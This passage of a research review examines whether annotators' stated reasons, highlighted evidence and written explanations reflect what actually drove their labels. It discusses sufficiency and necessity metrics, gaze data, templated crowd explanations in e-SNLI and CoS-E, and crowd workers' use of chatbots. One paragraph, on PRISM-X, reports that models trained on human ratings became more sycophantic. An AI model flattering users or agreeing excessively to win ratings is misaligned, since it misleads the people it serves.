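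Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the roughly four features on which the answers differed. The explanation matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those that didn't apply to the pair. Movva and colleagues found the 60.4% rate surprisingly high, given what Nisbett and Wilson had reported.

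The result shows that explanations often describe real differences between answers, but those differences may not have affected the choice. A rater who chose an answer for its bullet points and then praised its practical advice would pass the test if the advice really was more practical. A harder test would check whether formatting best predicts the choices of the raters who mention it. The study also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so it can't show whether raters who say "more accurate" are really choosing based on accuracy.

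*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes supplementing raters' preference labels with records of how they read the answers. If the Moon rater never looked at the paragraph containing the wrong year, the year can't have affected the choice. A long look at the paragraph would show only that the year might have affected it.

### Whether the named qualities add up to the verdict

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) describes an influential early project in which raters judged answers on 12 scales, including overall quality. Most later projects have asked raters only to choose between two answers. When a dataset includes both separate scores and an overall verdict, researchers can check whether the scores account for the verdict.

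*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested whether ten types of error, such as going off topic or repeating things, predicted raters' scores for overall quality. One group of raters marked the errors and a different group gave the scores. Six types of error helped predict the scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request had much smaller effects. The other four types were too rare to judge. The small effect of factual errors doesn't prove that the raters scoring quality were indifferent to them, because they may not have noticed them.

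A rater's overall impression can also influence the separate scores that are supposed to explain it. In the same study, raters sometimes saw an answer the model had written to a different question. They rightly called it irrelevant, but they judged it to contain more factual errors and contradictions too, even though neither should depend on the question. If a poor overall impression lowers every separate score, those scores will predict the overall verdict well without having caused it.

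*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a more detailed test. Seven students read 60 pairs of AI-written stories and chose the better story in each pair on five qualities and overall. The table shows how often they preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's, across 140 judgments of each kind.

| Judgment | Share preferring R1 |
|---|---|
| Provokes emotion | 61.4% |
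| Narrative complexity | 58.6% |
| Empathy | 52.9% |
| Authenticity | 47.9% |
| Engagement | 39.3% |
| Overall | 42.9% |

R1 won on three of the five qualities and averaged 52% across them but lost overall, perhaps because readers cared most about whether a story was engaging. The estimates are imprecise, though, with a 95% interval of 27% to 58% for the overall result.

Readers also seemed to weigh the qualities differently. Two gave relatively high weight to engagement and authenticity, while two others gave high weight to most of the qualities. Any two readers agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time, hardly more than chance. But for six of the seven readers, judgments on at least one quality matched their overall choices fairly closely. The researchers conclude that readers had different but coherent tastes. This is plausible, and some written comments support it, such as those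 that put clarity before emotional impact. However, each reader made all six judgments about a pair together, so liking one story overall could have produced some of the match.

The five qualities also left out writing style. Across the 60 pairs, readers tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.59). Shorter sentences might have made the stories more engaging. If so, readers who praised a story as engaging were right but didn't mention what made it so.

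People can also have a clear overall preference when their separate scores barely differ. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people read comments by an AI system and by a person on language that demeans disabled people. When judging sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI overall and 23.4% preferred the person. The researchers attribute this to the AI's style and structure. A slight advantage on each sentence could also produce a clear overall preference, because people may consistently choose the option they find slightly better.

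### What the guidelines leave out

A rater who rewards something the guidelines don't mention isn't necessarily making a mistake. Bullet points can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may deal with the user's next question. Guideline writers can't think of everything, and some leave criteria open on purpose. Dsouza and Kovatchev, for example, left "quality" undefined so that raters could interpret it for themselves. A rater in their study who chose an answer for its detail would not have been going against the instructions.

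The NVIDIA raters, by contrast, were instructed that length should not normally affect their choice. A rater who consistently preferred longer answers would be departing from the task. The resulting labels might still help the developer learn what users like, but "I followed the guidelines" would be a poor description of them.

This defence doesn't apply to the factual errors that raters missed in assertive answers. Someone who wants correct information but chooses an answer that is confident but false has failed by their own standard, regardless of the guidelines.

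Flattery is harder to classify because people may enjoy it and see nothing wrong with it, or they may mistake it for good advice. In *PRISM-X*, an AI grader used a ten-point scale to score each conversation for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted praise. With length and three other traits held constant, people's ratings were 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale for each extra point of sycophancy. Models trained on the ratings from the original study were also more sycophantic than models without this training. Yet some participants in the original survey had asked for chatbots that would challenge their views. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short conversation could harm them over time.

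A developer therefore has to decide how to treat a feature that predicts people's choices but is missing from their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* treats the omission as evidence: if someone prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, its method infers that they may not care about its weight. By the same reasoning, a Moon rater who writes only "more accurate" may not care about length. Ignoring length would correct the label's bias if padding swayed the rater against their wishes, but it would discard a real preference if the rater likes detailed answers and didn't think to say so.

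## Whether highlighted evidence is sufficient or necessary for a judgment

A rater who writes "more accurate" doesn't show which words led to that judgment. Some researchers also ask raters to highlight the words, which makes the reason easier to test. They can delete the highlighted words to test whether they were necessary for the judgment, or delete everything else to test whether they were sufficient. But researchers usually run these tests on a computer model's judgment, and the person who highlighted the words might respond quite differently to the same deletions.

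### Two measures for a highlight

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had labelled texts and marked the evidence for their labels. The texts ranged from film reviews to reports of medical trials. The team also proposed two measures. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to a label after reading the full text x, and let r be the highlight. Then:

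sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(r)

necessity score = p(x) − p(x without r)

A small gap means the highlight alone supports the label about as well as the full text does. A high necessity score means the model loses confidence in the label when the highlight is removed. DeYoung and colleagues call necessity "comprehensiveness" because a highlight that includes all the evidence leaves none in the rest of the text.

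Suppose a film review reads: "I loved every minute and I'm going again on Friday. The plot makes no sense." A rater labels it positive and highlights "loved every minute". A model might give these probabilities:

| What the model reads | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.90 |
| Only "loved every minute" | 0.85 |
| Everything except "loved every minute" | 0.70 |

The sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the highlight is nearly sufficient. The necessity score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which is low because the plan to go again also shows the opinion. If the rater had marked both phrases, deleting them would leave little except the complaint about the plot. The probability might then fall to 0.10, giving a necessity score of 0.80.

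DeYoung's team designed these measures for highlights that a model produces to explain its own labels. Because the same model gives both the label and the highlight, running it again without the marked words shows whether they influenced its label. When a person marks the words, the measures show only how the words affect a model's label.

### How people's highlights score

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the two measures to people's highlights from six datasets, using four kinds of model. Many of the highlights didn't score well, even though researchers often use such highlights as the standard for judging machine-generated ones. With the most accurate model, RoBERTa, average necessity scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. In E-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average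 sufficiency gap was 0.23, counting negative gaps as zero.

Better models made the highlights look more necessary but less sufficient. Necessity scores were very low for the simplest models and higher for RoBERTa, but in five of the six datasets, people's highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simplest models. This suggests that the scores depend on the model as well as the quality of the highlight. A likely reason is that a weak model hardly changes its probabilities whatever it reads, so almost any highlight seems sufficient and few seem necessary. In DeYoung and colleagues' figures, randomly chosen words had an average gap of only 0.005 for a weak model answering yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.33 for an accurate model reading film reviews.

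A model's default answer can distort the scores too. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments that people labelled as personal attacks or not, the model predicted "no attack" even when it had no text to read. Raters had marked nothing in a harmless comment that ended "have a good one", and this empty highlight had a gap of just 0.03, which would normally indicate excellent evidence.

Carton and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each score with the *null difference*, N, which is how much the full text raises the model's probability above the probability it gives with no text at all:

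N = p(x) − p(no text)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (sufficiency gap / N)

normalised necessity = necessity score / N

They limit results to the range 0 to 1. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 before it receives the film review, N is 0.40. Normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.40, or about 0.88, and normalised necessity is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. A model that tends to predict "positive" might start at 0.80, which would make N only 0.10. The same gap of 0.05 would then give a normalised sufficiency of 0.50, because the highlight alone raised the probability by only half as much as the full text did.

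After this correction, the highlights for harmless comments scored barely better than no highlight. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, highlights had seemed more necessary for refuting claims than for supporting them, but the correction removed that difference. A similar difference between negative and positive film reviews remained.

Normalised scores can be unstable, since a tiny change in probability can change the score a lot when N is close to zero. The scores also kept changing during training after the model's accuracy had settled. A score therefore depends on the version of the model as well as the highlight, which makes it hard to compare across models.

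Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested four more models and also found that scores for the same highlights varied widely between models. They argue that the sufficiency gap measures the influence of the unhighlighted text better than it measures the quality of the highlights. Part of their evidence is that models tended to label texts correctly when the gap was large. But some of that pattern follows from measuring the gap on the correct label, since a gap of 0.8 is possible only if the model gave that label a probability of at least 0.8 when it saw the full text.

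### Right and wrong answers from the highlight alone

When the probability a model assigns to its answer falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the drop is large but the answer stays the same. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) therefore counted correct answers. They trained the language model BERT on full texts, then tested it on full texts and on only the parts people had highlighted.

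| Dataset | Task | Accuracy on full text | Accuracy on highlight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Judge answers to questions about a passage | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a passage | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| E-SNLI | Compare two sentences | 89.7% | 73.9% |

In MultiRC, the highlights helped. In one story, a girl named Susan phones all five of her friends, and the text then describes what each friend said about coming to her party. A model that had to choose its own evidence got the number of calls wrong, but it answered correctly when it saw only the sentences a person had highlighted.

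The MultiRC highlights improved the model's accuracy on average, but they also made some answers wrong. The model answered wrongly from 26% of the highlights, and it would have got 27% of those questions right with the full text. Using the highlights instead of the full text therefore changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right.

The researchers also tested the effect of removing words from the highlights. The model still did better with the highlights than with the full text until about 40% of the marked words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm, so for this task a rater helps a model more by marking too much than by marking too little.

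### Why a highlight can fail

Some highlights make no sense on their own. In one FEVER example, the claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The passage names the album in one sentence and gives the release date in the next, but the rater's highlight omitted the title. The sufficiency gap was 0.995, close to the worst possible. The rater had read the title and perhaps saw no need to mark it, but someone who saw only the date wouldn't know which album it referred to.

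A highlight can also be sufficient without being necessary. A rater marked one of two insults in a Wikipedia comment. The model could classify the comment as an attack from that insult alone, but it could do so equally well from the other, so the necessity score was 0.001. Carton and colleagues tested for such repetition by deleting random words from highlights. In the film reviews and Wikipedia comments, highlights stayed sufficient without many of their words. In the three datasets where the task was to compare a text with a question, a claim or another sentence, sufficiency fell faster, probably because the evidence often depended on several words or sentences together.

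Other judgments depend on something being absent. A rater who calls a comment harmless has checked that it contains no attack, and has nothing to mark. In E-SNLI, raters marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when it neither followed from nor contradicted the other. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) avoids this problem by collecting highlights only where the evidence is explicit, but this leaves the other judgments without highlights. A missing caveat could also lead a rater to reject a chatbot's answer, but the rater couldn't highlight text that isn't there.

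Instructions also greatly affect what raters highlight. The original raters marked about 9% of the words in the film reviews, while people DeYoung's team hired to mark *all* the evidence marked 19% in a sample of 50 reviews. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), raters had to mark the smallest set of words sufficient to convey the moral meaning behind each label and, where possible, avoid using the same words for two labels. If one insult was the best evidence for both labels, raters would have to leave it out of the second highlight.

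Asking raters to highlight more isn't a complete solution, because a highlight that covers the whole text has a sufficiency gap of zero and removes all the evidence when deleted. Raters do sometimes mark too much. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters' written explanations mentioned, on average, only 57% of the words they had highlighted, and many highlights covered entire clauses. Kamp and colleagues found that in a hate speech dataset, the words marked by at least one rater were more sufficient than the words marked by every rater. They see this as a reason to collect several people's views of which words matter. It may be, but the combined highlights also contained more text.

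Finally, a model may rely on cues that no sensible rater would mark. For example, models trained to recognise arguments tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of what makes something an argument. Similarly, if most of the positive reviews in a model's training data were of one director's films, the director's name might raise the probability the model assigns to "positive". A highlight that left out the name would then seem insufficient, even though the rater had marked the right words.

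### When the model can't cope with fragments

Models usually learn from complete texts, so they may perform poorly on a few disconnected words even when those words are good evidence. The usual remedy is to train a model on highlights before testing it on them. When Carton's team did this in 2020, accuracy improved on four of the six datasets, and on three of those four it was higher than that of a model trained and tested on full texts. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the model rather than the highlights.

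But retraining can make highlights seem more sufficient than they are. In the later study, a model trained on both full texts and highlights got nearly 100% of the E-SNLI answers right from highlights alone, while the original model got only 89.7% right from the full text. Carton and colleagues suspect that the highlights revealed the labels. E-SNLI raters had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but could mark words only in the second for a neutral pair. A model could therefore learn that marks in the second sentence alone usually mean "neutral" without understanding either sentence.

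Testing with the original model probably underestimates how sufficient the highlights are, and testing with the retrained one probably overestimates it. The two results are close for FEVER, so these errors hardly matter there. The results for E-SNLI are 74% and almost 100%, so the quality of its highlights remains very uncertain.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes two further problems with retraining. If a model retrained without the marked words does just as well, those words may have been irrelevant, or the remaining text may contain the same information. The retrained model is also not the one people are using. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes training models on texts with *random* words missing. This prepares a model for gaps without teaching it where people tend to put their highlights, so it seems a better control for label leakage.

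Results from older models may also be out of date. Even the models that Kamp's team tested in 2025 had only 110 to 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A large modern language model can make much better sense of incomplete text, so many of the highlights that failed with smaller models might be sufficient for it. The raters' evidence would be no better than before, so the higher score would mostly reflect the model's ability.

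### Whether other people reach the same judgment

A highlight can be sufficient for a person but not for a model. In one E-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man who "sits" on a couch and the second describes him as "laying" down. A rater highlighted those two words. Most people would see the contradiction if they knew that both words described the same man at the same moment, but the model's probability for the "contradiction" label fell almost to zero when it was given only those words.

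The obvious test is to show people only the highlight and ask them for a label. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) used this design with film reviews. Participants saw only the highlighted parts, guessed whether the review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (very confident). They were told to be hesitant if the words seemed positive or negative but might not represent the whole review. This is sensible because "loved every minute" could come from a review that goes on to call the film a guilty pleasure and give it two stars.

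Testing whether highlighted words are sufficient for a judgment requires a comparison with randomly chosen words. People would get about half the reviews right by guessing, and more if the random words happened to include "awful" or "brilliant". If readers got 80% right from highlights and 70% from random selections of the same length, the raters' choice of words would account for only 10 percentage points.

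Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the marked words influenced the rater. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people read 201 sentence pairs from E-SNLI, each with its label and an explanation, and marked the words that supported the explanation. The overlap between their highlights was 0.89, where 1 means that both marked exactly the same words. Their overlap with the original highlights was 0.66 and 0.71. So people can highlight words consistently for a label they were given, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could explain judgments they hadn't made. Agreement among raters about which words support a label is good evidence that the words do support it, but weak evidence that anyone's judgment depended on them.

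Raters may not have meant to report what influenced them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes between highlights that summarise a text so that someone else can make a decision and highlights that support a decision already made. A rater who reads a whole review, labels it and then looks for a good quotation is producing the second kind, so it is a little unfair to test that quotation as if it were a summary.

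### Whether people look at the words that others mark

Eye movements might seem a better guide to what influenced someone, because they require no explanation. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) tracked the eyes of 20 people reading short texts, such as tweets and film reviews. Before each set of ten texts, the researchers told people to expect a certain style, such as politeness, but two of the texts had a different style. The researchers expected people to look longer at the words that conveyed the unexpected style. They then compared these words with those that other people had highlighted as contributing to each text's style.

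The overlap between the areas that people looked at most and the areas that others highlighted was between 0.26 and 0.31. This is no more than chance would produce, although De Langis and Kang describe it as some overlap. They counted an area as important if it scored above the median on a measure. If two unrelated measures each pick half the areas, a quarter of all areas will be on both lists and three quarters on at least one, giving an overlap of 0.33. Most correlations between the different measures of importance were also near zero.

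For "Thank you for your kind comment", people highlighted "thank you", but readers' eyes tended to rest on "your kind comment". The highlights could still be right. People look longer at words that take more effort to process, so "thank you", which they can recognise at a glance, could settle the judgment while taking up almost none of the reading time. Readers also spent a long time on names and film titles, which presumably had little to do with style. De Langis and Kang add that eye movements don't show when someone is retrieving a memory, so they wouldn't reveal that a judgment depended on one.

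Gaze should match highlights better when people are searching for something specific. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used gaze recordings of people who read a question and then looked for the answer in a short text, where other people had already marked the correct answer. If you picked one word from the marked answer and one from elsewhere in the text, readers had looked longer at the answer word about 60% of the time in English and Spanish and about 70% in German, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

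That is a weak match, given that everyone was looking for the same few words. Webcams track eyes imprecisely, but excluding wrong answers and the less accurate recordings barely improved the result. Readers also had to get through most of the text to find the answer, which was usually only two or three words long.

Gaze may be more useful for showing how difficult a judgment was. Brandl and colleagues found that people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) reports that eye movements also help indicate when a judgment about hate speech is uncertain or subjective. A developer could use gaze data to find labels that need a second opinion, without knowing what caused them.

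### Testing the rater's own judgment

In both comparisons of gaze with highlights, the two came from different people, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between readers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* avoids this problem by recording the raters' own mouse movements as they compare two answers. But such a recording can only rule out an influence, not confirm one.

To confirm that highlighted words drive people's judgments, researchers would have to remove the words and see whether the judgments change, as they have done with models. They could show the full text to one random group of raters and a version without the highlighted words to another. If 80% of the first group called a comment an attack and only 30% of the second group did, the highlighted words would be driving the judgment for raters in general. The researchers would need to rewrite the shortened version to read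 naturally, since people, like models, may react badly to text with gaps.

This test can still miss a real influence. Suppose a comment contains two insults, and a rater stops reading at the first, highlights it and labels the comment an attack. If the first insult were deleted, the rater would read on, find the second and give the same label. By the definition used so far, the first insult therefore wasn't a driver, even though the rater reacted to it. Researchers could detect its influence only by removing the second insult and then comparing the comment with and without the first.

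## Templated, careless and contradictory written explanations in datasets

Researchers usually ask for a written explanation to find out how highlighted words support a label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of highlights and explanations, many of them collected from paid workers on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Typically, a worker sees a text and its label, marks the important words, and types a sentence into a box that can't be left blank.

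These sites pay by the item, so workers earn more by writing quickly. If each explanation pays 10 cents, someone who thinks for a minute about each one earns $6 an hour, while someone who pastes in a stock phrase every ten seconds earns $36. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes that requiring a justification improves the quality of people's judgments, but it also forces workers to write something when they have nothing to say.

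Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that researchers often ask workers to explain labels that other people or a computer assigned. If the worker isn't sure the label is right, the explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

### Three kinds of bad explanation

One pair of sentences in the E-SNLI dataset is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck". The label is *entailment*, meaning the second sentence follows from the first. A worker in a hurry could explain the label by joining the two sentences with "implies". This explanation follows a *template*, a stock sentence with gaps for the material in the question. It restates the question and would fit any pair with the same label.

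Other explanations are too vague to support one label over another. In CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice questions, some workers explained the correct answer by writing "this word is the most relevant", which they could have written about any of the answers.

An explanation can also support a different label from the one it is meant to explain. In another pair, the first sentence says there is a red truck behind some horses, and the second says the horses are becoming suspicious of the speaker's apples. The label is "contradiction", but the explanation, that the truck "does not imply there are apples", is a reason to call the pair neutral. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) wrote this explanation themselves, rather than taking it from a hurried crowd worker, to show a language model what a good explanation looks like in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*.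 They were explaining somebody else's label, and may well have disagreed with it.

### E-SNLI and its templates

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 workers explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers had to reuse at least half of the words they had highlighted and add some they had not. Software rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. These rules may have encouraged templates, because joining the two sentences with "implies" is an easy way to satisfy all of them.

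Camburu and colleagues listed 56 templates, searched for explanations that nearly matched one, and had workers rewrite the 11% that did. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the necessary reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall, but 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. The dataset has about equal numbers of each label, so these rates should average about 12%; the sample may have contained fewer entailment pairs. Camburu and colleagues attribute the high rate for entailment partly to the incentive to write less, which led workers to give one reason where several were needed. The second sentence in entailment pairs also often just repeated part of the first, which left little to explain.

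Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated a sample of 51 entailment explanations into formal logic. They judged 37% to be invalid arguments and another 31% to be valid but redundant. Because the sample is small, the true share of invalid arguments could be anywhere from about 25% to 51%.

"Invalid" is also a harsh word for nearly half of these arguments, which only lacked a plausible extra premise, as everyday explanations often do. The rest, about 20% of the sample, contained a logical error or no recognisable argument. That share is close to Camburu's error rate for entailment, though the two teams used different standards.

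After the clean-up, Camburu's team identified 28 templates that were still common, such as "X is another form of Y", and called them a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that a template isn't always a defect. "A violin is an instrument" follows an obvious formula, but it is enough to explain why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument.

### CoS-E and its successor

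Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected the CoS-E explanations for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). They gave workers each question with its correct answer and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. Only one worker explained each question, so there was no second explanation for comparison. The software required each explanation to have at least four words. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy after their checks.

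The second version of the dataset has 10,962 explanations. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, 529 of them read "rivers flow trough valleys", spelling mistake included, probably because one worker kept pasting it in. That phrase just meets the four-word minimum. Another 134 read "health complications", including the explanation of why people fill a printer with ink, so the minimum evidently didn't apply to everything in this version. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" account for 522 more. Together, these phrases make up about 11% of the dataset, not counting nonsense that appears only once, such as one worker's explanation of why a girl thought boys had "cooties", which was "american horror comedy film directed".

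Even noisy explanations can be useful for training. Adding them during training raised a model's accuracy on the first version of the dataset from 63.8% to 65.5%. Including them in the test as well raised it to 89.8%, but the workers who wrote the explanations had seen the correct answers, and 58% of the explanations contained them.

In 2021 another team released ECQA to correct these problems. Its writers had to explain why the right answer was right and why the others were wrong. For a question about what results from applying for a job, the CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". ECQA's explanation is that an interview follows and leads to employment, which is much better. It then adds, "Applying for a job may not result in the other options." That sentence is close to a template and isn't a good reason to reject the other options, which include anxiety and less sleep.

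### Readers' preferences between crowd and model explanations

Wiegreffe, Hessel and their team asked people to compare crowd-written explanations with ones by GPT-3, a 2020 language model much weaker than current ones. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct label and some sample explanations they had written. Three readers judged each of 250 examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Preferred the crowd's | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
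|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| E-SNLI | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-3 did worse when crowdworkers had written the examples it was given. With these examples, readers preferred its explanations in only 44.8%, 34.4% and 24.8% of cases. When given examples from CoS-E, it reproduced the line about rivers and valleys.

Readers didn't always agree with each other, and they seem to have cared a good deal about style. Their judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable correlated more strongly with its grammar (0.31) than with whether it supported the label (0.22) or added new information (0.05). In any case, GPT-3 was only justifying labels it had been given.

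Newer models can also justify almost any label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four open models to explain each possible label for 500 sentence pairs, and let them decline if a label made no sense. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair. The four people who had previously worked on the same pairs together explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. A plausible explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

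### When several explanations are valid

Two people can give different explanations for the same label without either being careless. *LiTEx* sorted the explanations for 1,002 E-SNLI pairs, three per pair, by the kind of reasoning they used. In 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations used more than one kind. For example, one person wrote that a sweatshirt ruled out a tank top because people don't usually wear the two together, and another wrote that nobody would wear a tank top in Alaska. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the same categories to two more datasets, including cases where people chose different labels.

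This variety makes explanations harder to grade automatically. A program that compares each explanation with a single reference answer may mark the Alaska explanation wrong simply because it isn't about wearing two tops.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement by asking annotators to judge their own work. Four trained annotators labelled the 500 pairs that Zuo and colleagues later used, and explained their labels. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names and decided whether each one made sense for its label. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, and 82.8% were upheld by most of the other annotators. The annotators were trained and the pairs were chosen for being ambiguous, so these rates may not apply to anonymous crowd workers.

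One pair consisted of a statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and a statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator labelled the pair a contradiction, explaining that the text gave the price in cents, not dollars. On second reading, the annotator rejected that explanation, apparently having realised that a low minimum price does not determine the maximum, although two colleagues accepted it. But the original explanation may still have been an accurate report of why the annotator chose the label.

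### Explanations that workers didn't write

E-SNLI and CoS-E came out before ChatGPT, so their defects came from people. Workers today can ask a chatbot to write the explanation. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task.

Recent estimates of how many survey takers use language models vary widely by site. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two sites and flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a site popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk for using language models. The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of Prolific users said they had used language models for some of their survey work.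 *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* found that asking workers not to use language models, or making them harder to use, reduced their use, but it remained common.

Most of these workers are probably people pasting in text, not programs acting alone. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of AI agents on most survey sites. The exception was again Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the data seemed to come from bots, though probably mostly older, scripted bots.

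These figures are for summaries and surveys, and workers who explain labels may behave differently. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) collected explanations of people's own moral judgments and removed only 14 participants for suspected AI use, leaving 1,528. People could leave the explanation box blank, and did for over a third of their responses, so they had less reason to ask a chatbot for help. But the researchers removed people only if their text was long and detection software flagged it as likely AI-written, so they may have missed others.

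If the Moon rater asked a chatbot which answer was better and copied its verdict and reason, the chatbot's opinion would be the main driver of the label. If the rater chose an answer first and only then asked for a reason, the label would still be the rater's own, but the explanation would show only what a chatbot could say in favour of that answer.

### What automatic checks catch

| Check | Catches | Misses |
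|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | Nearly empty answers | "Rivers flow trough valleys" |
| List of templates | Both sentences joined by "implies" | The same template with some words cut |
| Search for repeats | Phrases pasted in many times | Nonsense that appears once |
| Guessing the label from the explanation | Wording that suits another label | False claims in suitable wording |
| AI-text detector | Long, typical chatbot prose | Short or reworded chatbot prose |

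The E-SNLI filter flagged explanations fewer than ten edits away from a template. One worker explained the pair about the pickup truck with "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", which is the "implies" template without the orange vest and a few other words. If an edit means changing one character, this explanation is at least 23 edits from the full template, so the filter would miss it. That may be the better outcome, because leaving out the vest shows that the worker knew it was irrelevant.

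Camburu and colleagues also trained a program to guess the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses could help find explanations that don't match their labels. But the program might learn that "doesn't mean" usually signals a neutral pair, regardless of whether the rest of the explanation is true. It can also guess wrong when an explanation is good, because the same explanation can fit two labels. "A woman is a person" explains both why "a woman is in the park" implies that a person is there and why it contradicts the claim that nobody is.

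A language model can check the content, but it may score it too highly. In Zuo's study, models scored their own explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when the models scored explanations one at a time, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when each model saw all of its explanations for a pair together. Comparing rival explanations seems to make a model give lower scores.

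*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, and 44 had noticed AI-written responses. They relied mostly on writing style, which is a poor guide when a worker edits the text. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* instead used keystroke records, which can show that someone pasted in an answer but probably not that they retyped one from another screen.

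### Carelessness is different from not knowing

A bad explanation is weak evidence about whether its writer knew the real reason. A worker may understand why a label is right but type a template to save time, and some of the vague notes in Wu's choice-blindness experiment may have been written for a similar reason. The workers who explained E-SNLI and CoS-E labels hadn't made the choices they were explaining, so the error rates for those datasets can't measure how often people confabulate.

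Removing careless explanations may not make the remaining ones more accurate about what caused the raters' judgments. Suppose 60 of 100 raters know why they chose an answer, and 20 of the 100 write stock phrases. If those 20 are as likely as the others to know their reasons, removing their explanations leaves 80 raters, of whom 48 know their reasons, which is still 60%.

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and explanation from the same person where possible, or at least asking the person who writes the explanation whether they agree with the label. They also suggest having a second worker edit each explanation. Editing should make the justifications clearer and more accurate, but the editor doesn't know why the first person chose the label. An editor who replaces "it just sounded right" with a sensible point about the evidence may improve the justification but remove the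 only true statement about why the person chose that label.

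## Whether a reason that did not cause a choice can still express a person's values

Even if length swayed the Moon rater, the words "more accurate" may still express a sincere wish for accurate chatbots. A sceptic could deny that the words tell us anything about what the rater values:

1. A stated reason reveals a value only if that value moved the person to make the choice.
2. The value in the stated reason did not move the person.
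3. Therefore, the stated reason does not reveal a value.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Reasons as causes

The best-known support for the first premise comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which appears in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson holds that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards a kind of action with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch might want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it.

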